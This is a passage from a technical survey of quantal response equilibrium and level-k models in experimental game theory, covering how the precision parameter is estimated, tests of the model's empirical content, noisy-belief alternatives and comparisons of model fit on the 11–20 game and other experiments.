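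This is good evidence for the model, with two limits. The participants came from the same pool as those in the traveller's dilemma, so the experiment doesn't show that the same λ would work elsewhere. They also had several rounds to learn, and a model that assumes correct beliefs should work better once players have had a chance to form them. In the first round of the more competitive treatment, the average price was 88, close to the 90 a level-1 player would choose, and it fell only as people gained experience.

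### Estimating λ

To estimate λ by maximum likelihood, the analyst computes the QRE for each possible value and picks the value that makes the observed choices most likely. A faster method avoids computing any equilibrium. If players' beliefs are correct, the observed frequencies are a good estimate of those beliefs, so the analyst can use them to calculate each action's expected payoff and then fit the logit formula directly.

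Bland and Turocy applied both methods to Ochs's data:

| Periods | Up | Left | λ, computing the equilibrium | λ, using observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.285 | Infinite | 0 |

The two methods agree in the middle blocks but give opposite results in the last block of four periods. In that block, Row chose Up less than half the time and Column chose Left only 28.5% of the time, although Up and Left were the better actions given the other player's choices. Because both players chose the worse action more often, the faster method estimates that they chose at random. But their choices were also close to the Nash equilibrium, in which Row plays Up with probability 0.5 and Column plays Left with probability 0.2. Both players are indifferent there, so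 small deviations barely lower their expected payoffs. Under the slower method, no QRE with a finite λ fits better than the Nash equilibrium. Four periods provide too little data to put much confidence in either result.

Estimates of λ can be far off even if the model is exactly right. Turocy simulated 100 data sets from Ochs's game, with each player making 50 choices at a true λ of 1.5. When he computed the equilibrium each time, the estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half fell outside 1.05 to 1.88. Estimates from the faster method averaged 1.35 and were the lower of the two in 86 of the 100 data sets. Bland and Turocy show that the direction of this bias depends on the game, so an analyst cannot apply a standard correction.

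### What λ measures

The size of λ depends on the units of the payoffs, so it can't be read directly as a score for rationality. Restating payoffs in cents instead of dollars divides λ by 100 and leaves every prediction the same. McKelvey and Palfrey converted payoffs from different experiments to 1982 cents for this reason. According to Turocy, their estimates still differed, at about 1.3 for a game with four actions and 0.25 for one with five.

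Common units would be enough if people responded to absolute payoff differences. Multiplying all payoffs by ten would then have the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, and errors would become much rarer. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested this by changing the size of the payoffs while keeping the Nash equilibrium the same. They found little support for the predicted changes in behaviour. An analyst who estimates λ in a game with small stakes therefore can't rely on it to predict play in the same game with large stakes. This is also why Goeree and colleagues used a version of Luce's rule for the centipede game. Its predictions stay the same when all the payoffs double, whereas the logit formula would predict very few errors at the last decision, where a quarter of players still passed.

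λ often changes with experience too. In Ochs's experiment the equilibrium method gave a slightly lower value in the second block and much higher values after that. Players may have become more careful, or they may have learned what their opponents were doing. The model cannot distinguish these explanations, because it assumes correct beliefs from the first period. A careful player who misjudges the opponent looks like a careless player with an accurate belief.

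The same happens with anything else the model leaves out. If some participants dislike risk or care about the other player's earnings, but the model's payoffs are only money, their deliberate choices look like errors and usually lower the estimate of λ.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) fits λ to the play of large language models and describes how λ can also be confused with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Temperature and λ affect the choice probabilities in the same way, so the fitted value reflects both.

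### A non-strategic share of zero

A QRE has no parameter for the share of players who are strategic. Every player in a QRE has correct beliefs about the others and responds to those beliefs with some error, so the non-strategic share is zero by assumption. McKelvey and colleagues found that versions that allow λ to differ between people fit significantly better, but the non-strategic share is still zero in these versions as long as everyone's λ is above zero.

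If some players are non-strategic, the model attributes their choices to noise. Suppose one of two actions is worth 10 cents more than the other, 60% of players always choose the better one, and the remaining 40% choose at random. The better action then gets 80% of the choices. A logit model in which all players are strategic also predicts 80% when λ = 0.139.

Data from a second game could separate the two explanations. If the payoff difference rises to 20 cents, then with the same λ, 94% of players should choose the better action. If 40% of players choose at random instead, the share stays at 80%. When behaviour barely responds to higher stakes, as in McKelvey and colleagues' experiment, some players may not be strategic. But people may instead judge payoffs in proportion to the stakes, in which case all of them could still be strategic.

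If λ is zero, choices don't depend on beliefs, so nobody is strategic. At any higher λ, everyone counts as strategic, however close to random their choices are. The two estimation methods therefore give strategic shares of 100% and 0% from the same choices in the last four periods of Ochs's experiment.

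## Testing a quantal response model

An analyst can fit a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) to any set of choices, and the fitted probabilities are often close to the observed ones. How much we can learn about the players from a close fit depends on which choices the model could not have fitted, which depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions about the payoff disturbances.

### Why a good fit can mean nothing

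The logit formula assumes that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Haile and colleagues proved that if the analyst drops either half of this assumption, the model has no testable content in a single game. In any finite game in which players choose simultaneously, every pattern of choices that gives each action positive probability matches some QRE exactly if the disturbances must average zero but need only be independent or identically distributed, not both.

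*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example with one player and two actions. Action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 2, yet 90% of people choose A. To match this, the analyst adds nothing to B's value and adds a disturbance to A's, which is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The disturbance averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0, but nine times out of ten A appears to be worth 3, so the player chooses it.

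These disturbances are independent but have different distributions. A circular dial marked from −10 to 10 can generate disturbances with identical distributions. A pointer stops at a random position, which gives the disturbance to B, and the position 2 units further round gives the disturbance to A. Each disturbance is equally likely to fall anywhere on the dial, so both have the same distribution and average zero. A's disturbance is 2 higher than B's unless the extra 2 units carry it past 10 to the bottom of the scale, where it is 18 lower. That happens 10% of the time, so the player again chooses A 90% of the time.

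Both constructions work because a disturbance can average zero and still favour the same action most of the time. When disturbances are i.i.d., no action is favoured in this way. With two actions, each is equally likely to get the larger disturbance, so the worse action is never chosen more than half the time.

In a game, the analyst calculates each action's expected payoff from the opponents' observed choices, then constructs disturbances for each player that reproduce that player's choices. Each player is then responding to the others' actual choice probabilities, so the observed pattern is a QRE. An analyst who can choose the disturbances this freely could describe any group as entirely strategic, even if 90% of its members chose the worse action because they never looked at the payoffs.

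### What the usual assumptions exclude

Goeree and colleagues replied that applications of QRE had not used this freedom, since they had assumed i.i.d. disturbances. They also proposed a version called regular QRE, which places four conditions directly on the choice probabilities:

- Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
- Continuity: a small change in expected payoffs never makes the probabilities jump.
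- Responsiveness: if the expected payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, players choose that action more often.
- Monotonicity: players choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

Interiority and continuity are technical conditions. Monotonicity rules out the example above, in which 90% of people choose the worse action. The logit formula satisfies all four conditions.

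A version of matching pennies shows how much they exclude. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser pays 1, except that Row gets 9 instead of 1 when Row plays Up and Column plays Left. Up is better for Row if Column plays Left more than a sixth of the time. Left is better for Column if Row plays Up less than half the time.

Monotonicity implies that Row plays Up at least half the time. If Row played Up less often, Left would be better for Column, who would then play it more than half the time. But that would make Up better for Row, who would then play it more than half the time, a contradiction. Similar reasoning puts the probability of Left between a sixth and a half. These limits allow only 16.7% of all possible combinations of the two probabilities.

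If the prize of 9 falls to 0, the same argument implies that Row plays Up at most half the time and that Column plays Left between a half and two thirds of the time, which allows about 8% of the possible combinations. The regions allowed in the two treatments touch only where both players choose each action half the time. If Row players choose Up 60% of the time in both treatments, no regular QRE fits, even if the disturbances change from one treatment to the other. Across both treatments together, regular QRE allows only about one in 72 of the possible results.

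In Ochs's experiment, which had a prize of 4, monotonicity requires Up at least 50% of the time and Left between 20% and 50%. The first three blocks of data satisfy this. The last block, with Up at 45.5%, does not, but it covers only four periods.

The logit formula may not narrow the prediction further inside such a region. Goeree and colleagues show that a logit QRE can reach any point in the interior of the 16.7% region if each player has a separate λ. The model makes a sharper prediction only if both players have the same λ.

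Monotonicity can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to irrationality. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the player can judge the last two almost exactly but has only a vague idea of the first. If the disturbance to the first option's value is normal with a variance of 10, the player chooses that option about a quarter of the time and almost never chooses the second, which is worth more. Monotonicity is guaranteed if the disturbances are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between options makes no difference. An option that is unusually hard to evaluate, or that stands out on the screen, can break this condition. In 2005 Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of non-monotone choices.

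The theorem and the reply are compatible. Haile and colleagues show that a good fit in one game is informative only if the analyst's extra assumptions rule out a large part of the possible outcomes. Goeree and colleagues show that common assumptions rule out most of the possible outcomes in some games. Neither result shows that real players' errors satisfy those assumptions.

### Finding out what the model allows

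Haile and colleagues recommend simulating the outcomes that a specification allows in the game being studied. For a logit QRE, the analyst computes the equilibrium for many values of λ and checks how much of the space of possible outcomes these equilibria cover.

A game from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper illustrates the problem. Each player has three actions, one of which loses 15 if the opponent makes a particular choice. For all but the lowest values of λ, the logit QRE gives this risky action a probability of almost zero. As λ changes, the remaining probability can be split between the other two actions in almost any proportion, provided the equilibrium action gets at least half. Many other theories would also predict that people avoid the risky action, so a close fit here is weak evidence for QRE.

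### Changing the payoffs

Stronger tests compare games that have the same actions but different payoffs, and assume that the disturbances have the same distribution in all of them (invariance). In many applications, researchers estimate a new λ for each treatment and so give up this evidence.

Haile and colleagues derive a simple test that compares choices in two games. The analyst calculates each action's expected payoff in both games, using the opponents' observed choices, and ranks the actions by how much their expected payoff rose from the first game to the second. If the model holds, players choose the top-ranked action at least as often in the second game as in the first. The same is true of the top two actions combined, the top three, and so on.

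The disturbances may not be invariant, because errors may grow with the stakes, as McKelvey and colleagues' results suggest. A test could therefore fail because the disturbances changed, not because people ignored their opponents. Changing only the opponent's payoffs reduces this risk, because the player's own stakes stay the same. This comparison is also more useful for estimating the strategic share, since only a new belief about the opponent would give the player a reason to behave differently.

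Another way to test the model is to remove an action. Suppose a first mover can choose among three actions and the second mover sees the choice before replying. Removing one action does not change how the second mover replies to the other two, so the first mover should choose each of those at least as often as before. This test needs a weaker form of invariance, but it works in fewer games.

### Cyclic monotonicity

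Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a formal test for any number of games. It needs invariance but no particular distribution of disturbances. Suppose someone played each game with the choice frequencies they used in another. If they make quantal responses, exchanging frequencies between two games cannot raise their total expected payoff. The same holds for longer cycles, in which each game takes its frequencies from the one before. In symbols, the condition for a cycle of games is

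Σₘ Σⱼ (uⱼᵐ⁺¹ − uⱼᵐ) pⱼᵐ ≤ 0

where uⱼᵐ is the expected payoff of action j in game m and pⱼᵐ is the probability of choosing it. This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. With two actions it means only that players choose an action at least as often when its advantage over the other grows.

Melo and colleagues tested the quantal response model with 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. Two players, Row and Column, each picked a card: One, Two or Joker. In the basic game, Row won if one player picked One and the other picked Two, or if both picked Joker. Otherwise, Column won. The winner got 30 points and the loser got 10. Three other versions changed some of Row's payoffs but left Column's the same.

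In the pooled data, the test rejected QRE decisively, with a statistic of 68 against a critical value of 30. All of the violations came from Row players. Their average choices suggest what went wrong. One version raised Row's payoff from 10 to 20 when both players picked One. Compared with the basic game, Row's expected payoffs and choices changed as follows:

| Row's card | Change in expected payoff | Change in share of choices |
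|---|---|---|
| One | +1.65 | +20 points |
| Two | +3.24 | −13 points |
| Joker | −0.02 | −7 points |

Row players chose One more often when its payoff went up. Column players also chose One more often, which made Two the best reply for Row, but Row players chose Two least often. Row players' total expected payoff would have been 0.09 points higher if they had swapped their choice frequencies between the two games, which is a small violation of the quantal response model. Comparing this version with the other two gives larger violations, of 0.19 and 0.39 points.

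A level-1 Row player, who expects Column to pick at random, would also have chosen One, so these players may have been responding sensibly to a wrong belief. But only one session included this version, for ten rounds, so they had little time to learn.

When Melo and colleagues tested each person separately, they rejected quantal response for only 29 of the 96 at the 5% level, and for 41 at the looser 20% level. This is evidence that people differ and that pooling them causes some of the rejections. The individual test assumes a belief for each person and checks only whether the person's choices are a quantal response to that belief. For the belief, they tried the person's own play in the opposite role, the opponents' actual choices and the person's stated beliefs, and got broadly similar results.

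The test can reject a quantal response model, but passing it does not show that the other 67 people were strategic. In two of the three sessions, participants played only two of the four games, so the test had few choices in which to detect a violation. Someone who ignores the payoffs and chooses with the same frequencies in every game always passes, because swapping identical frequencies between games changes nothing. For the same reason, a group in which 60% of players best respond to correct beliefs and 40% choose uniformly at random satisfies cyclic monotonicity exactly.

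### Estimating the disturbances from the data

Melo and colleagues had to assume how people value money, although allowing for risk aversion made little difference to their results. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) uses players' choices to estimate both how they value money and the distribution of disturbances.

In a game with two actions, the difference between a player's expected payoffs from each action is a linear function of the opponent's choice probability. If the analyst holds the player's own payoffs fixed and varies the opponent's, the opponent's behaviour changes, and the player's responses trace out the distribution of disturbances. The analyst then repeats this with different payoffs for the player. Under QRE, both sets of responses must give the same distribution, so finding two different distributions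 is evidence against the model.

Hoelzemann and colleagues first tried the flexible test on simulated data from 2,000 rounds. At the 5% level, it wrongly rejected a true QRE in 7% to 8% of samples. When they instead assumed logit errors and the true distribution was different, they wrongly rejected QRE in 33% of samples for one distribution and in all of them for another. The flexible test rejected QRE in at least 98% of samples when the players were level-1, level-2 or level-3. It was less reliable with 200 rounds, rejecting QRE in only 49% or 26% of samples when both players were level-1, depending on the distribution of errors.

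One hundred students in Vienna then each played 200 games of matching pennies with varying payoffs. Players in both roles reacted about as strongly to a change in their opponent's payoff as to a change in their own, which is direct evidence that many of them were thinking about their opponents.

With logit errors and no risk aversion, the test rejected quantal response for 70% of the students. That share fell to about half when Hoelzemann and colleagues allowed either the errors or the value of money to be flexible, and to 30% when they allowed both. An analyst who took every rejection under the standard model as non-strategic play would therefore have seriously underestimated the share of strategic students. Some of the fall could reflect the weaker power of a flexible test with 200 choices per person.

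The test rejected even the flexible model for the group as a whole, although the model achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random guessing. With 10,000 rounds of data, a test can detect departures from a model that are too small to matter for most purposes, so the analyst should report the fit as well as the test result.

Small and very large errors were more common in the estimates than the logit formula implies, and moderate ones were rarer. The students also overvalued the action at the top of the screen by about €3, or 6% of the maximum reward. A standard logit model cannot represent this bias because it assumes that the disturbances do not favour any action.

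### Noise in beliefs

QRE puts all the noise in the choice of action and assumes that beliefs are exactly right. But a player's beliefs may also vary. In the matching pennies game in which the loser pays 1 and Row can win 9, Row should play Up if the probability of Left is above a sixth (about 17%). A Row player whose estimate of that probability varies between 10% and 25% will sometimes play Up and sometimes Down, and will look careless even though each choice is a best response to the player's belief at the time.

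In *Stochastic Equilibria*, Friedman (2022) built on this idea with a model called noisy belief equilibrium. Players always best respond, but to beliefs that vary randomly around the opponents' true behaviour. The beliefs must be unbiased and must shift in the same direction as the opponents' behaviour when it changes. The model's predictions are often similar to those of QRE. The main difference is that players never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponents do. An analyst whose data include such choices therefore has to add another source of error, such as a tremble.

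Friedman and Ward (2024), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, measured noise in both actions and beliefs. Their participants played versions of matching pennies in which one of player 1's payoffs varied, and stated their beliefs about the opponent five times for each game. They received no feedback to learn from, yet the highest and lowest of a person's five answers differed by 23 percentage points on average. When people changed their stated belief, they tended to change their action to match, so the variation was not just careless reporting.

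Friedman and Ward then estimated how well they could predict each person's choices if they removed one source of noise and kept the other. The two sets of predictions were equally accurate on average, so noise in beliefs was about as important as noise in actions. A model that allows only for noisy actions will treat some changes in belief as poor responses to payoffs.

The data supported monotonicity and responsiveness, given people's stated beliefs. Beliefs also moved in the right direction from game to game, but they were biased, contrary to both QRE and noisy belief equilibrium. (In a 2019 draft, Friedman and Ward had reported systematic violations of both models' conditions.)

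Friedman and Ward also found that people whose own payoff varied from game to game reasoned more strategically in a later task that was the same for everyone. Since they had assigned the roles at random, the role must have caused the difference. An estimate of the share of strategic players may therefore depend on the game and the role as well as on the people taking part.

### M equilibrium

*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) drops the requirement that beliefs are correct. Goeree and Louis point out that a QRE requires everyone to hold the same belief about each opponent, and that any experiment that asks for beliefs will contradict this. In M equilibrium, only the order of expected payoffs matters. Players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, given their beliefs. These beliefs can be wrong and can differ between people, but they must give the same payoff ranking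 of actions as the opponents' actual behaviour.

In the same matching pennies game with a prize of 9, this means Row plays Up more than half the time and Column plays Left between a sixth and a half of the time. If the true probability of Left is 30%, a Row player may believe it is 20% or 80%, since Up is better in either case. There is no λ to estimate, and the prediction is a region that contains every regular QRE.

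Goeree and Louis tested M equilibrium with five versions of matching pennies. Nash equilibrium, QRE and the level-k model each predict that behaviour will be the same in all five. Choices and stated beliefs differed significantly between the versions, and beliefs did not match choices in any of them. M equilibrium is consistent with these results, but it is also easier to satisfy than the other theories. *S Equilibrium (2023)*, which proposes another alternative, argues that the regions of choices and beliefs M equilibrium allows can be unrealistically large even in simple games.

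M equilibrium is useful as a check before fitting a quantal response model. If people choose worse actions more often than better ones, judged by their own stated beliefs, no value of λ will make the logit formula fit. An analyst cannot use M equilibrium to calculate a likelihood or estimate the share of strategic players, because it does not assign probabilities to the points in its region.

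## Combining errors with limited reasoning about others

People who play a game only once cannot learn how often their opponents choose each action, yet QRE assumes that they know these probabilities. Few participants could calculate them in their heads, and those who could would also need to know the opponent's precision, λ, and trust the opponent to do the same calculation. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) note in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game* that QRE typically predicts the final rounds of a repeated experiment well, but that correct beliefs are generally unrealistic when people play only once.

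The level-k model does not require players to have correct beliefs, but analysts usually add errors to players' choices without letting other players expect them. Level-1 players tremble or make logit errors, yet level-2 players respond as if level-1 players never erred. Several other models let players expect errors from each other and make errors rare when they would greatly reduce a player's payoff. These models differ in how much error a player expects.

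### Quantal level-k

In 1994 the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson combined logit errors with levels of reasoning, in a model that Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k. Let Q(B; λ) stand for the logit choice probabilities of a player with belief B about the opponent and precision λ. The three levels then choose as follows:

P₀ = uniform random choice

P₁ = Q(P₀; λ₁)

P₂ = Q(Q(P₀; λ\*); λ₂)

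Level-2 players know that level-1 players make errors but may misjudge how often. They believe level-1 players have precision λ\*, but the true precision is λ₁. The analyst estimates five parameters: λ\*, λ₁, the precision of level-2 players' own choices, and the shares of level-1 and level-2 players.

In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, the first two steps of the repeated substitution at λ = 1 give the choices of a level-1 Row player, who plays Up 98% of the time, and a level-2 Column player, who plays Left 28% of the time. If level-2 players instead believe that level-1 players have a precision of only 0.1, they expect Up 60% of the time and play Left 45% of the time.

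Each further round of substitution adds one level of reasoning. If the rounds converge, QRE describes players who reason without limit. If they don't, as at λ = 3, players who reason one level further can behave very differently.

### Noisy introspection

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt proposed noisy introspection in 2004. A player considers what the opponent will do, what the opponent expects the player to do, and so on. Each further step is harder to think through, so its precision is lower:

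P = Q(Q(Q(… ; λ₂); λ₁); λ₀), where λₖ = λ₀/tᵏ and t > 1

The player's own choice has precision λ₀. The player attributes a lower precision, λ₁, to the opponent and believes the opponent attributes a still lower one, λ₂, to the player. Far enough along this chain, precision is so close to zero that choices are practically random whatever the starting belief, so the model makes a single prediction even in games with several equilibria.

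With λ₀ = 1 and t = 2, Row expects Column to play Left 44% of the time and plays Up 97% of the time. Column plays Left only 32% of the time. Row overestimates this frequency because Row underestimates how well Column anticipates Row's choice. As t approaches 1, the prediction approaches the QRE, in which Row plays Up 89% of the time and Column plays Left 31% of the time. If t is very large, both players behave like level-1 players with logit errors.

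In this version everyone reasons in the same way and nobody is level-0, so, as in QRE, the strategic share is 100% by assumption.

### Heterogeneous and truncated QRE

Players may also differ in precision. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, developed two models of this kind. In heterogeneous QRE, each player has a λ from a distribution with density f(λ). Players know the distribution but not the λ of any particular opponent, so they respond to the average choice probabilities:

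σ(a) = ∫ P(a; λ) f(λ) dλ

Here P(a; λ) is the probability that a player with precision λ chooses action a. Beliefs about others' errors are still correct on average.

In truncated QRE, players do not imagine opponents above some limit of precision. In the simplest version, λ can be 0, γ, 2γ and so on. A player with λ = kγ is at level k and considers only the levels below, in their true proportions. If f(h) is the share of players at level h, the player's belief about the chance of meeting a level-h opponent is

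bₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k−1)) for h < k

and the player's choice probabilities are

Pₖ = Q(Σ bₖ(h)Pₕ; kγ)

Players at higher levels therefore make fewer errors and hold more accurate beliefs, but all of them underestimate their opponents' precision. Rogers and colleagues justify this assumption partly by overconfidence. They also argue that a player who could work out a more precise player's choices would generally want to make the same ones.

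As γ grows, every player above level-0 gets closer to a best response. If the levels also follow a Poisson distribution, the limit is the cognitive hierarchy model.

Rogers and colleagues had 74 students at two Californian universities play 17 matrix games once each. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and the observed frequencies score 100%, their log-likelihoods give the following results:

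| Model | Same parameters in every game | New parameters for each game |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 33% | 82% |
| QRE | 50% | 71% |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 53% | 72% |
| Truncated QRE | 60% | 86% |

The cognitive hierarchy fits better than QRE if the analyst estimates a separate average level for each game, but these estimates range from 0 to almost 14. In one game the best estimate is that everybody was level-0, although 63% of players chose the same action out of three. With one set of parameters for all 17 games, the cognitive hierarchy fits worst.

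In another of their games, two players each decided whether to accept a bet. Some knew beforehand that they could only lose by accepting, and they accepted 5.5% of the time. Others knew they could only gain, and they accepted 97% of the time. QRE predicts 13% and 79%, because the same λ must also fit the frequent mistakes of players who did not know whether they would gain or lose. Truncated QRE predicts 5% and 95%.

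### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed *The 11–20 Money Request Game* to make levels of reasoning easy to see. Each of two players requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more shekels.

The obvious choice for a player who ignores the opponent is to request 20. A level-1 player expects this and requests 19, for a total of 39. A level-2 player requests 18, a level-3 player 17, and so on. Level-1 players would also request 19 if they expected a random choice, because each number from 11 to 19 would then have a 10% chance of winning the bonus. That chance adds 2 shekels on average, so requesting 19 would yield an average of 21, compared with 20 for requesting 20.

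The Nash equilibrium is random. For 19 to be worth exactly 20, the opponent must request 20 with probability 0.05, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. For 18 to be worth 20, the opponent must request 19 with probability 0.10. The same reasoning gives the other probabilities:

| Request | Level | Nash equilibrium | Arad and Rubinstein's participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
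| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 or less | 4 or more | 50% | 20% |

Under the level-k interpretation, almost three quarters of participants were at levels 1 to 3. But Goeree and colleagues point out that requests for 17, 18 and 19 also had higher expected payoffs than a request for 20, given what the other participants requested. A request for 17 was worth 23 shekels on average. QRE therefore also predicts that these requests will be common, and a model in which players expect central numbers might too.

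In *Explaining Behavior in the "11-20" Game*, Choo and Kaplan (2014) changed the size of the steps between possible requests. In one version, players could request 20, 19.5, 19 and so on, and won the bonus by requesting either 0.5 or 1 less than the opponent. Level-1 players should then request 19.5 and level-2 players 19. In the ordinary game, 73% of students made a choice that matched levels 1 to 3, compared with 41% of classmates who played with half-unit steps. In the next year's class, 40% did so with half-unit steps and 7% with quarter-unit steps. In the quarter-unit version, a quarter of students requested exactly 19, the level-4 choice. Many of them may simply have gone down by a whole unit, since the smaller steps probably did not make them reason more deeply.

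When Choo and Kaplan added logit errors that players expect each other to make, players' levels were still hard to estimate. The two classes that played with half-unit steps did not differ significantly in their choices, yet the estimated share of level-2 players was 51% in one class and 93% in the other. The estimated shares of level-0 players were only 2% and 4%. However, level-0 players in this model always request 20, so the model must attribute every other request, however careless, to a strategic player. The low level-0 shares are therefore not strong evidence that nearly everyone was strategic.

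### Putting the amounts in a different order

Goeree and colleagues found a way to separate the models. They put the amounts in a row of ten boxes and gave the bonus to a player whose box was immediately to the left of the opponent's. In the baseline version the amounts rise from 11 on the left to 20 on the right, which reproduces the original game. In the extreme version the order is

19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20

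If level-0 players request 20, level-1 players should choose the box to its left. In the extreme version this box contains 11, level-2 players should choose 12, and only a level-9 player would choose 19. If people keep the same level across versions, each box should be chosen as often in one version as in the other.

Many people in the extreme version requested a high amount such as 19. The share who requested 20 also rose, from 10% in the baseline to 27%. Both choices make sense for someone who is unsure what the opponent will do. Requesting 11 is better than requesting 20 only if the chance that the opponent requests 20 is above 45%. Requesting 19 is better than requesting 20 if the chance that the opponent requests 18 is above 5%.

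For this experiment Goeree and colleagues used a version of noisy introspection with levels. Level-0 players choose uniformly at random, and each higher level makes a logit response to the level below:

Pₖ = Q(Pₖ₋₁; λ)

This model is quantal level-k with a Poisson distribution of levels and a single λ, which players estimate correctly. With λ at about 0.54, the value estimated from the baseline, a level-1 player in the extreme version requests 19 about 34% of the time. A level-2 player expects some opponents to request 18 and so requests 19 about 62% of the time.

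The participants were 144 students in Zurich. Half of them played the baseline, the extreme version and a third order, three times each and without feedback. The other half played similar games with amounts from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 8. Goeree and colleagues fitted every model to the 11–20 baseline alone and then predicted choices in the other five games. They also asked participants how many of the 23 others in their session would choose each box, and tested the models' predictions of these beliefs. A score of 0% is as good as random guessing, and 100% means reproducing the observed frequencies exactly. The last column shows the level-0 share that follows from each estimated Poisson distribution:

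| Model | Errors | Choices | Beliefs | Level-0 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, level-0 requests 20 | Tremble | 17% | −6% | 16% |
| Level-k, level-0 requests 20 | Logit | 60% | −5% | 20% |
| Level-k, level-0 is random | Tremble | 39% | −2% | 20% |
| Level-k, level-0 is random | Logit | 49% | −1% | 38% |
| QRE | Logit | 79% | 66% | None |
| Noisy introspection | Logit | 81% | 64% | 25% |

QRE and the first level-k model fitted the baseline almost equally well, but QRE predicted the other games far better. The estimated share of level-0 players ranges from 16% to 38% depending on the level-k variant, even though every estimate comes from the same 72 people playing the same game.

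Noisy introspection did not predict choices significantly better than QRE. QRE had a lower estimated precision, so its predictions were flatter and were penalised less when wrong. The models' predictions differ more clearly on how consistently each person chooses. In 27% of cases, people chose the same box all three times they played a game. QRE predicts 6% because it gives everyone the same choice probabilities. Noisy introspection predicts 16%, which is still too low, because in that model people at different levels favour different boxes.

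Players' stated beliefs suggest that they expect a range of behaviour. In the 11–20 games, nobody expected all 23 others to choose the same box, and 87% of the answers spread the others over three to seven boxes. Goeree and colleagues interpret this as evidence that players know others make errors. But players would also give spread-out answers if they expected opponents to use different levels of reasoning and never make errors. The cognitive hierarchy model includes such players, and Goeree and colleagues did not test that model.

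In Choo and Kaplan's data, level-k with logit errors fitted significantly better than QRE in all four groups. However, they compared the models on the same data they had used for estimation, and did not penalize level-k for having seven parameters when QRE had one. A cognitive hierarchy with logit errors, which has only two parameters, also fitted better than QRE in all four groups, so the extra parameters probably don't fully explain level-k's better fit.

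### Comparing models on games they have not seen

A model with more parameters can fit the estimation data better just by adapting to chance patterns in it. This is called overfitting, and analysts usually check for it by testing each model on data they held back from estimation.

Wright and Leyton-Brown used cross-validation on their ten pooled data sets. They divided the 142 games at random into ten parts, estimated each model on nine and calculated the likelihood of the choices in the tenth. They repeated this until each part had served once as the test, then repeated the whole procedure with nine other random divisions. Because they held back whole games, a model could not do well by memorising which action was popular in each game. But many participants played several games and so appeared in both the estimation and the test data, which makes the test less informative about how well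 a model would predict a new group of people.

They compared QRE, noisy introspection in its original form, level-k with trembles, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy and quantal level-k. In QRE and noisy introspection, players make an error less often the more it reduces their payoff, but they are not divided into levels. Level-k with trembles and the cognitive hierarchy have levels but no such errors. Each pair did better than the other on some data sets. Quantal level-k, which has both features, predicted best overall. It assigned the choices in the held-back games a probability about 10¹⁰⁹ times as high as random guessing did, compared with about 10⁹⁰ times for the cognitive hierarchy. These ratios are so large because each is a product over roughly 1,400 choices. For a typical single choice, quantal level-k gave a probability about 20% higher than random guessing, and the cognitive hierarchy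 about 16% higher.

The estimated precisions were odd, however. Level-1 players had a λ of 0.16, but level-2 players seemed to believe it was 0.05 (λ\*). Perhaps people think others are that careless. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that level-2 players may instead expect a mix of level-1 and level-0 opponents. The model cannot represent this belief, and a low λ\* is the closest approximation.

To check, they tested 28 variants of the model. One variant, with only two parameters (an average level and a single λ), predicted better than the original. It is a cognitive hierarchy with logit errors, in which players know λ and the true proportions of the levels below them. Its formula is the same as that of truncated QRE, except that λ is the same at every level above zero. A few variants with seven or more parameters predicted slightly better still, but their performance varied more across divisions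 of the games.

The choice of error model also affected the precision of the estimated level-0 share. With trembles, level-k gave a share of 18%, but anything from 1% to 42% was plausible, because a strategic player who trembles looks like a level-0 player. Under quantal level-k, the share was 32%, with a range of 29% to 35%. Logit errors become rarer as the payoff lost by making them grows, and random choices do not, so the analyst can tell them apart. The narrow range depends on assuming that strategic players make logit errors and that level-0 players choose uniformly at random. If level-0 players follow simple rules instead, the estimate could change a lot.

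### Noise that varies from game to game

Researchers had designed most of the games in that comparison to test particular theories. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, instead generated their games at random. They created 1,208 games with two actions per player and payoffs from 1 to 50 points, and collected choices for both roles, which gave 2,416 decision problems. The 4,673 participants, recruited online in the United States, each played 20 games against changing opponents and without feedback, making 93,460 choices in total. They earned one cent per point in one randomly selected game. Every game had at least one Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, so the sample excludes games like matching pennies.

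Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action directly from the eight payoffs in a game, with no theory of how people reason. They used its accuracy on held-back games as a benchmark. A model's completeness is its improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the neural network's improvement:

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
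| Level-1 with logit errors | 82% |
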